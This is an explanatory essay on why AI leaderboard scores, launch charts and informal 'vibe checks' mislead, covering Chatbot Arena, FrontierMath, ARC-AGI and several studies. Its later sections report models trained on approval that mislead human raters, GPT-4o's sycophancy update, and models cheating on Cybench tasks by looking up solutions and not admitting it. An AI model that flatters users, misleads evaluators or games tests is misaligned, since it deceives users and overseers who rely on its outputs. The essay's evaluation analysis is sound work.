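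New ways of collecting votes have introduced new biases. In March 2026 the Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies had an advantage. The Arena now estimates and removes both effects, as it does with the effect of length.

The ranking measures how often the site's visitors prefer one model's answer to another's, on questions they chose themselves. This is useful to a company building a chatbot for similar people. It is less informative about hard problems, because a visitor who can't solve a problem may not notice that a confident answer is wrong. Conversations also averaged only 1.3 exchanges in the data that Chiang and colleagues described, too few to reveal much about how a model handles a long task. To provide a harder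 test, the Arena has had a separate Expert ranking since November 2025, which uses only votes on the 5.5% of prompts that demand the most specialised reasoning.

Large differences in rating are much harder to explain away than small ones. LLM Reference lists ratings from 953 to 1528, a gap at which the top model should win about 96% of votes against the bottom one. An advantage of 20 points from lucky selection, or 43 from longer answers, is far smaller than that gap, but it can easily decide which of several close rivals ranks first, which is the result that companies advertise.

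The Arena no longer relies on preference alone to evaluate agents. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, also tracks what happens during a task, such as whether people download the files an agent makes or have to correct it. These measures can mislead too. One originally counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a person pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. In September 2026 the Arena changed the score to include every turn it could judge, so getting something right the first time now counts.

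## Judging a model's intelligence by impression

Many people never look at a leaderboard and instead judge a new model by how clever it seems after a few minutes of use. Thane Ruthenis argued in the LessWrong post *A Bear Case* (2025) that such vibe checks are easy to game, because a better personality makes a model seem smarter even if its ability hasn't changed.

### Models that feel smarter

Users were very fond of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ruthenis guesses that they liked it mostly because it was more appealing to talk to than OpenAI's models. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, people reported that it "feels much smarter", but it seemed to Ruthenis that OpenAI had changed only the model's personality. Ruthenis's post includes no measurements of either model, so the updates may also have made them more capable.

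Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, had a similar effect on Ruthenis at first. Its summaries seemed intelligent and informative, but the impression wore off with more use, as Ruthenis decided that most of the content was filler.

A reader can also do some of a model's thinking without noticing. Ruthenis calls this eisegesis, meaning reading one's own ideas into a text. Suppose someone asks for research ideas and gets eight vague suggestions. The person picks the most promising one, interprets it in the way that makes most sense and asks the model to continue. If the other seven would have led nowhere, that choice was a large part of the work, even though it feels tiny because it conveys only three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3). Ruthenis thinks a model left to itself would pick the good idea no more often than chance, or one time in eight. Anyone could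 test that by asking the model to choose before the person does.

Eisegesis, or reading one's own meaning into a text, affects impressions of a model most in philosophy, brainstorming and broad overviews, where a reader can make sense of an answer in many ways. It has little effect when the answer is a sum or a program, because the reader can check the sum or run the program.

A model's charm shouldn't affect its score on a benchmark with an answer key, but Ruthenis distrusts benchmarks for other reasons. Ruthenis thinks that models mostly solve problems whose solutions are in or close to their training data, and that people overestimate how far models generalise because they don't know what the data contain. The reworded exercises in Olmo 3's training data make this more plausible for short programming problems. Ruthenis also suspects that some gaming goes undetected and that test conditions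 are tidier than real work.

Someone who discounts both impressions and scores has to say what evidence they would accept. One reader complained that Ruthenis's conditions for changing position amounted to waiting until models already had general intelligence. Another replied that this is hard to avoid, because researchers have often been wrong about which tasks require general intelligence. Ruthenis had forecast that existing methods would fall short of general intelligence, but accepted that AI solving mathematics might overturn that forecast. AI has since proved open problems, which makes the forecast harder to defend.

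### Going back to the same work

A researcher who replied to the post admitted to being swayed by models that sound smart, but thought people are much harder to fool if they try each new model on the same serious work. Between 2022 and 2024, the researcher tried models on mathematical problems every few months and got only fake mathematics. Claude 3.7 could answer questions about a large collection of notes fairly accurately, which saved days of rereading when the researcher returned to an old project. Claude 4 could help turn a rough idea into a theorem and proof, and sometimes correctly went a step or two beyond the notes.

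A model's pleasant manner can't explain why its formulas were correct. Eisegesis (reading one's own ideas into a text) explains part of the benefit, as the researcher accepted, because a person still chose which suggestions to keep. But that person had the same freedom to choose among earlier models' suggestions, which were rarely close enough to anything useful.

Ruthenis answered that the claim about vibe checks applied to immediate impressions of a new model "based on how it talks", not to more careful investigation. This narrower claim is easier to accept, but it leaves open how much a careful user can still get wrong.

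The researcher's own account gives reasons for caution. The Claude 4 project may have had a clearer task and better notes than earlier ones, and someone else in the discussion asked whether the researcher had become better at using models. OpenAI's o3-pro also wrote proofs that looked right on a quick read but were circular. When the researcher questioned a weak step, the model could produce another argument of the same kind to support it, so finding the error took a lot of time. Even serious users can misjudge AI, and experienced programmers have been wrong about whether it was speeding up their own work.

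### One assistant with three personalities

Ruthenis's examples can't separate personality from ability, but an experiment can come closer by changing the personality of a single model. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2025) had 150 people plan a day trip to New York with a text assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions set five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) to all low, all medium or all high. Fifty people used each version for up to ten minutes and then rated it.

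Users rated the medium version the most intelligent, at an average of 4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for the low version and 3.82 for the high version. The table, which uses the study's test statistics, shows how often a random user of the medium version would give a higher rating than a random user of another version. Ties count as half, so 50% would mean no difference.

| Rating | Medium above low | Medium above high |
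|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 72% | 68% |
| Trust | 67% | 59% |
| Intelligence | 66% | 64% |

Personality explained about 10% of the variation in likeability ratings, compared with about 5% for perceived intelligence and 4% for trust. The difference in trust between the medium and high versions was small enough to be due to chance. So an assistant can seem more intelligent than another without clearly gaining more trust.

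Some users found the low-personality version flat, while one compared the high-personality version to "a teenage cheerleader" and thought its manner made it less credible. People gave higher ratings to an assistant whose traits were closer to their own. But the medium version was the closest match for most people, and the link between matching and perceived intelligence was no longer statistically significant once Rahman and Desai controlled for which version each person had used.

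The assistant that people rated most intelligent didn't have the highest task completion rate. Of the 50 people in each group, 41 finished all seven planning steps with the medium version, 44 with the low version and 45 with the high version. Those differences could easily be due to chance, and completion is a crude measure of ability because nobody graded the itineraries.

The low version's instructions made it less conscientious, which may have made it worse at the job. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) told models to act as if they were "extremely lazy" and "extremely careless", among other things. The models' scores fell substantially on MMLU and by 20 to 40 points on tests of safety. Instructions to be more extraverted hardly changed MMLU scores but lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test built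 around common misconceptions, by 4.6 points for GPT-4.1 and 6.8 for Llama 4 Maverick. Rahman and Desai's experiment therefore supports Ruthenis's claim that personality changes how intelligent a model seems, but the effect was modest, and part of it may have come from users noticing real differences in ability.

### Confident answers and missed errors

A confident tone can make people less likely to notice errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. Paid online workers, told to look things up if necessary, marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

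| Instruction to the model | Answers with errors, according to workers | Answers with errors, according to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found the most errors in them. The workers marked about 57 cautious answers as wrong for every 100 that the researchers marked, but only nine assertive answers for every 100.

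These ratios are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and knew what the experiment was about. The instructions also changed what the models wrote. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the error rate the workers found moved in the opposite direction to the one the researchers found, which is hard to explain unless tone affected the workers' judgement. Complicated language didn't have this effect.

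A general impression can also affect judgements about details. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers answers to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to contain false statements. The workers still marked them as factually wrong more often, probably because they had already decided the answers were bad.

Other workers rated the answers' overall quality, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Confidence may not have caused most of the difference in quality ratings, because a good answer may also sound more confident. When the researchers told models to be assertive, ratings rose only slightly. None of these ratings measured perceived intelligence directly.

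### Training a model for approval

Developers can raise approval directly, by training on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model that has learned to predict people's ratings. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that people approve, and w the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × w

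Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and people approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 60%. If training raises the share of correct answers to 75%, approval rises to 70%. But approval also rises to 70% if the share of correct answers stays the same and training makes the wrong ones more convincing, so that people approve 60% of them. Someone who looks only at the approval rate can't tell which happened.

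Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can make a model's answers more convincing without making them more correct. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. In one version of the reading task, the reward came from a model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Paid readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and students had ten minutes to judge each program. After training, approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 points in the two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, while the share of correct answers barely changed. On reading questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, approval rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the other.

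The trained models made up better evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs often passed the simple tests the students wrote but failed harder ones. That isn't surprising, because the models had been rewarded for passing the two easiest tests of each programming problem.

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviews the code and concludes that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. This is a serious objection to using the results as a guide to ordinary training. The readers' mistakes still show that people in a hurry can approve more of a model's wrong answers even when its accuracy hasn't improved. The paper also doesn't dispute that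 training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

### Friendlier models that make more mistakes

Changing how a model talks can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had a language model rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer tone while keeping the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

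The warmer models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief (for example, that the capital of France is London) and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The researchers also trained two of the models on colder versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so warmth is a likelier cause than the extra training.

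Scores on MMLU and GSM8K hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Someone comparing the warm and original models on these two benchmarks would therefore have missed most of the problem. These tests don't usually include a worried or mistaken user for the model to agree with.

If people also find the warmer models more intelligent, their impressions would improve as accuracy fell. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test this, because they measured the models' errors, not people's opinions. Rahman and Desai's results suggest that the effect would depend on the degree of warmth, since their most expressive assistant seemed less intelligent than the moderately expressive one.

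### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault called sycophancy. The updated model also encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced users' anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the problem.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

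Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, programming and conversation, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried it and seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in how models behave also talked to it, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh that impression against the good scores and the users' apparent approval. It released the update, then began to withdraw it on April 28.

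Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the tests and user trials over the vibe checks. OpenAI largely agreed, and promised to block future releases over concerns raised in vibe checks, even if the numbers looked good.

The episode supports Ruthenis in one way, because users' approval was also an impression, and it favoured the worse model. OpenAI measured how much users liked the update, which doesn't show whether they also trusted it more or thought it more intelligent. The warning came from impressions too, but those of people who knew the earlier models well and spent a long time with the new one.

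But none of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers feel that something is off about a model that turns out to be fine. This one success is good evidence that testers can notice things the scores miss, but without that number it is weak evidence of how reliable their judgement is.

### Turning vibe checks into a method

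In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) tried to make vibe checks systematic. They surveyed 51 people, nearly all with technical backgrounds, and 82% had tested models informally, most often by trying tasks from their own work and comparing answers side by side. When judging answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the answer fitted their way of working, so most were judging more than charm. And 86% had used a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

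The researchers draw on the survey and 40 published comparisons to define vibe-testing as people adapting both the tasks and the standards for judging answers. Their automated version starts with a description of a user, such as a beginner learning Python. A language model rewrites benchmark problems as that user might ask them, and two competing models answer. If only one model's program works, that model wins. Otherwise, language models judge the answers from the user's point of view on qualities such as clarity and tone. They judge each pair twice, once in each order, in case they favour whichever answer comes first.

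The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, on 100 short Python problems.

| Imagined user | Original problems | Reworded, with nothing personal added | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

On the original problems, GPT-5.1 won 1% of comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B for the intermediate learner and 91% for the advanced developer. Correctness can't explain this difference. If GPT-5.1 had been the only model with a working program on more than 1% of the problems, it would have won more often for the intermediate learner. By the same reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B could have been the only one with a working program on at most about 8%. So on roughly nine problems in ten, both models were right or both were wrong,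 and the winner depended on what the judges thought the user would like.

GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained more, like a tutor. An imagined beginner preferred the explanations. When the rewritten problem made clear that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 did much better. Its low win rate on the original problems mostly reflected how it writes when it hasn't been told who the reader is, and was weak evidence about its ability to program or even to teach.

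Language models made these judgements about invented users. In a small check on other pairs of models, six graduate students agreed with the judges 89% of the time on original problems, but the results on rewritten problems were inconclusive. Rewriting the problems also changed the prompts' length and added requirements. The differences between users on the original problems are therefore better evidence than the jump from 3% to 77%.

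### Making an informal check harder to fool

A person can use parts of this method without the software. Hiding the models' names and shuffling their answers keeps reputation out of the comparison. Style still affects the judgment, as Chatbot Arena's blind votes show, so it helps to decide whether an answer is correct before judging how well it reads.

Correctness is easiest to judge when the answer is already known or a computer can check it. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, workers missed most of the errors in confident answers even though they could look things up. For tasks without a single right answer, checking for a list of specific faults can help. In the same study, people who first checked for particular errors gave overall ratings that depended more on those errors. When brainstorming, users can see how much of the judgement is their own by asking the model to pick its best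 idea before they choose one.

Choosing the tasks before trying a new model prevents someone from remembering only the questions it answered well. Running the old model again on the same tasks also helps, because users get better at writing prompts and may credit the new model with their own improvement. The tasks should stay private, or they may end up in training data.

A handful of tasks can distinguish two models only if one is much better than the other. If two equally good models compete on ten tasks with no ties, one of them will win at least seven by chance about 34% of the time. One will win nine or more only about 2% of the time.

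A fixed list of tasks also misses whatever its author left out. Before updating GPT-4o, OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no release test for it. It has since said it is adding such tests. Free conversation with a model is a good way to find faults that the list misses, and repeatable tasks can then show whether those faults are real.

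## How one model gets several scores

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of hard, mostly unpublished math problems. Four months later Epoch AI, which runs the test, measured about 10% for the version OpenAI had released. Both numbers can be right, because a score also depends on how much computation the testers allow, how many attempts they count and what they accept as a success.

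### o3 on FrontierMath

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, so a computer can mark it. Earlier models had solved no more than 2% of the problems, but The Decoder gives o3's announced score as 25.2%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own, much lower result for o3 on April 18, 2025.

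Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computation, or tested o3 on different problems. An early version of FrontierMath had 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290 from a later version. This difference can't account for the whole gap if the later version includes the original problems. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers, which would be about 16% of the larger set even if o3 had failed every added problem.

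The model had also changed. According to BusinessGhana, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version "is a different model" and that all its computation settings were smaller than the one the foundation had tested. Candid.Technology reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general.

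OpenAI's December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, but the higher one made the headlines. Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, noted that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI didn't know how OpenAI had obtained the higher ones. Its own test of o3-mini gave 11%, while the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* cites 20% with eight tries and 32% with a programming tool. It seems most likely that o3's higher score came from more computation and a stronger version of the model, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

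Epoch AI's own choices also affected its score. In November 2025 it gave models ten times as many tokens (pieces of text) to work with, because they were increasingly running out. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes how Epoch AI then found errors in the test and, in a June 2026 update, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose across the board but rankings stayed similar, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Both of o3's scores were therefore probably somewhat too low.

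### Who paid for the problems

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that. OpenAI gave permission shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about the arrangement. In January, Fortune (2025) called this "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes each company's rights to the benchmark. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the solutions to all but 50, for which it gets only the questions. Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with contributors.

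OpenAI had the answers, but that doesn't mean it trained on them. A model that had memorised them should also have scored well in Epoch AI's test, so the released o3's 10% is some evidence that it hadn't. It is weaker evidence about the December version, which was a different model. Access can also help without training on the problems, because a developer that sees where its model fails can adjust the harness or look for similar training material, which OpenAI's rivals couldn't do.

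The 50 problems with withheld solutions provide a partial check, because a model that had memorised the other answers should do worse on these. But for a model that scores around 25%, only a gap of about 13 points or more would stand out clearly from chance, so the check would miss a small advantage from memorisation.

### One try, several tries or a vote

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

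1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of success on one try. With p = 0.4 and five tries, this is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

A tester can also take the model's most common answer, a method called majority voting. In five attempts, the right answer usually wins if it appears twice and the wrong answers are all different, but it must appear at least three times if the model always makes the same mistake.

| Scoring rule | If wrong answers all differ | If wrong answers are all the same |
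|---|---|---|
| One try | 40% | 40% |
| At least one of five tries correct | 92% | 92% |
| Most common of five answers | 71% | 32% |

Counting a question as solved if any of five tries succeeds is reasonable when the user can easily check answers, for example by running a program. Otherwise, the user has five answers and no way to know which one is right. Majority voting doesn't need an answer key, but it takes five times as much computation as a single try.

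Real models gain less from extra tries than this formula predicts, because some problems are easy for them and others are beyond them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one try and 68.7% within four, whereas a 55.9% chance on every task would have given 96% within four. The newer GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one try and 99.2% within four. The improvement was 32 points on one try and 31 within four, but it would look like 19 if the older model's four-try score were compared with the newer model's single try.

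### A disputed chart

OpenAI's GPT-6 announcement in September 2026 included results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model handles unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 scored 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, GPT-6 used OpenAI's own harness, which changes two settings.

A commenter in *GPT-6 Astra*, a Hacker News thread started by kibae, called the chart "extremely misleading" and quoted a statement from OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol would score roughly 30% with the same harness. On that estimate, the new model gained about 70 points rather than 92, which is still a huge improvement. The chart also makes GPT-5.6 Sol look far worse than Opus 5, when the two might be about equal. Opus 5 might also have scored higher with different settings, so the chart doesn't show which of them is better.

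OpenAI says the changed settings better match real use and don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. That is a fair reason to use them for GPT-6, but it applies equally to the older model.

### Four launches in one week

GPT-6 came out in the same week as Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares their launch scores on the coding test DeepSWE. Muse Spark scored 75.4%, GPT-6 74.1%, Gemini 73.7% and Fable 67.4%.

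Those numbers, which appear to put Meta first, came from more than one experiment. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reports that Meta's score was for a "max" setting, which customers couldn't use because Meta was still holding it back for safety testing. OpenAI reported each model's highest score at any level of effort, which partly selects for lucky runs, as with Meta's many variants on Chatbot Arena.

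Companies also take many of their rivals' scores from published results or public leaderboards, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) acknowledges. Marie doesn't object to this if the test conditions match. But a company may tune the harness for its new model and compare the result with a rival's older score from a less favourable setup.

The same model can therefore have very different scores in two announcements. The table compares OpenAI's figures for AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, with those in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*.

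| Model | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4% | not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | not listed |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | not listed | 49.6% |

Someone who combined the two columns would conclude that Muse Spark beats GPT-6. They would also conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol beats GPT-6, although OpenAI's own figures put GPT-5.6 Sol 23 points behind. Marie suggests that the companies used different test versions, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring rules.

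The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher, even within one company's table. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Meta reports 68.3% for Opus 5 and 66.9% for Muse Spark when partly finished tasks earn partial credit. When only finished tasks count, Muse Spark leads 32.0% to 31.4%. Both leads are too small to be strong evidence that one model is better.

The harness alone can change a model's score substantially. Marie cites researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points with a harness called SWE-agent, without changing the model. Testing every model with the same harness makes for a fairer comparison, but that harness may suit one model better than another. Customers tend to use a model with its developer's own software, so a score from the developer's harness can better indicate what they will get.

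### Passes and solved tasks

A model can also pass a task without doing the work the task is meant to measure. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode. They gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, and checked every attempt for cheating, such as looking up a published solution. A language model and a pattern-matching program reviewed the records, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

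The models passed 210 of 506 attempts, a pass rate of 41.5%. But 78 of those passes, or 37.1%, involved cheating. The solve rate, Dreadnode's term for the share of attempts that passed without any sign of cheating, was 26.1%.

*Background*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that a measurement should be judged by the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. By that standard, looking up solutions in these runs was cheating, though the word may seem harsh because nobody had told the models not to. The standard makes sense here because the puzzles stand in for new security problems, which have no published solutions.

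But the solve rate can be too low, because it counts every pass with signs of cheating as a failure. Some of those models might have solved the puzzle honestly. When Kouremetis and colleagues reran the tasks with an instruction to solve them legitimately, the average solve rate rose to 36.0%.

| Model | Passes out of 23 | Passes without cheating | Passes without cheating, after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
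| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to be one of the weaker models in this table when only honest passes counted, but it did best after the instruction. Each model attempted each task once under each condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues warn that chance could explain a difference of four tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain Opus 4.8's gain of 12 tasks.

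Leaving out every attempt with signs of cheating, whether it passed or failed, gives 132 solved tasks out of 339, or 39%. That is close to the rate after the instruction, but doing this can distort a score if models cheat more on hard tasks. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, and METR didn't consider any of the three estimates reliable.

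### Why earlier audits found so little cheating

Two earlier audits of Cybench had found far less cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which Hamin and Edelman wrote for CAISI, reported a rate of 0.3%, and Kouremetis and colleagues cite the Meerkat study, which found 3.4%. CAISI's rate is a share of all attempts, including failed ones, while Meerkat's is a share of passes (16 of 464). Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of all its attempts, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

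Some of the remaining difference comes from how each group defined a cheated pass. CAISI counted a pass as cheated only if cheating had produced it. Dreadnode counted any pass in which the model had tried to cheat, even if the model searched for a solution, found nothing and then solved the puzzle itself. CAISI also found that models tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they cheated successfully.

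CAISI also studied older models, but it caught only o3 and GPT-5 passing Cybench tasks with solutions from the internet. Dreadnode gave every model web-search tools and, in its main runs, didn't forbid looking up answers. Other testers' standard instructions may discourage this. CAISI describes its figure as a lower bound because its software could miss cases. Dreadnode's figure could be too high, because its team didn't separately measure the accuracy of the language model that did the first review.

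Results for GPT-5.4 suggest that a model's cheating rate, like its score, depends heavily on the test conditions. In Dreadnode's tests, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 56.5% of tasks with no instruction, 30.4% with the ordinary instruction and 8.7% with a stern warning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a rate of 14.1% on its own security tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

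### What a score report should disclose

A benchmark report should state exactly which model the testers used, at what setting, and whether customers can use it too. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but different safeguards, which could change their scores on security tasks. The report should also give the test version, the number of tasks and the random error.

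The software engineer Addy Osmani asks companies to publish the exact harness, resource limits and configuration with their scores. They should also publish the instructions, the number of tries and the rule for combining those tries into a score. OpenAI did part of this well for SRE-Bench by giving separate scores for one try and four. A comparison should also give the source of each number, so that readers can see which scores the company measured and which it copied. If a developer paid for the test or has seen its answers, the report should disclose that next to the score.

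For tasks that involve tools, the report should define cheating and give two scores, one counting cheated passes as successes and the other counting them as failures. Asking the model whether it cheated isn't enough, because AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models didn't reliably admit to it. AISI reviews records of the runs by hand before publishing capability results. Publishing those records would let outsiders recount the passes, but it could also put private test problems on the internet. For a test like FrontierMath, giving an independent auditor access to the records would be safer.

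## ARC-AGI, a test of learning something new

Developers can prepare a model for most benchmarks because they know what kind of questions to expect. François Chollet tried to prevent this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI), a set of puzzles that each follow a different rule. Practice on one puzzle is supposed to help little with the next, so a high score should mean that the model can learn something new.

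### Buying skill with data

A developer can raise a program's skill at a known task almost without limit, Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. Neither makes the program better at learning anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it hasn't met before. In simplified form, the definition is

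intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × D / (P + E)]

The value of a task is how much we care about it. P is the share of the task's solution that the system's starting knowledge supplies, and E is the relevant new information it receives during training, measured on the same scale. D, the generalisation difficulty, is how much of the solution is missing if a system has only its starting knowledge and the simplest program that does well on the training examples.

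For example, suppose a program learns that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. If −0.1 turns out to be true, that rule fails, but a program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would get it right. A task like this has a D above zero because the simplest summary of past cases doesn't work for the new one.

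Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with D = 0.6, and both start with P = 0.1. One needs E = 0.2 and the other E = 0.8. The first scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.67, so the first is three times as intelligent on that task.

Nobody can calculate D, P or E exactly for a real model. All three depend on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and no general procedure can find that length. The value of each task is also a subjective choice. An ARC score is therefore the share of puzzles solved. ARC is designed to keep P and E low, but the score doesn't divide by them.

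Chollet doesn't claim that this is the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

### A puzzle worked through

An ARC puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then gets one more input grid and has to choose the output grid's size and fill in every cell. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. The original rules allowed three tries.

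In one of Chollet's examples, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. A simpler version uses a row of eight cells. In the first pair, the input has red in cell 2 and blue in cell 7, and the output has red in cell 6. In the second pair, the input has red in cell 1 and blue in cell 4, and the output has red in cell 3. Red moved four cells the first time and two the second, so the rule can't be to move a fixed distance. Both times, red stopped immediately to the left of blue.

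The test input has blue in cell 3 and red in cell 8. A person would probably put red in cell 4, because red looks like an object that slides towards blue and stops when they touch. The rule "put red immediately to the left of blue" also fits both examples, but it would put red in cell 2, and red would have to pass through blue to get there.

The examples alone don't determine which rule is right, so people also rely on assumptions about how objects behave. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only assumptions that people are born with. He took these from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology, and they cover objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things, so knowing a lot of facts shouldn't help.

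### Hidden puzzles and human solvers

The 2019 collection had 400 training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles and 200 private ones. Most were written by hand, because a developer who figured out how a puzzle-generating program worked could solve every puzzle it produced.

Novelty can protect a test even after some of its questions leak. A model can memorise the answer to a leaked history question, but a leaked ARC puzzle should be little help with a puzzle that has a different rule. This protection works only if the hidden puzzles differ from those the model has seen. Chollet acknowledged that their concepts might overlap somewhat. Vakde goes further in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, saying that the training puzzles contain every concept the evaluation puzzles need. If Vakde is right, the test measures how well a model recombines familiar ideas, which is still harder than recalling an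 answer.

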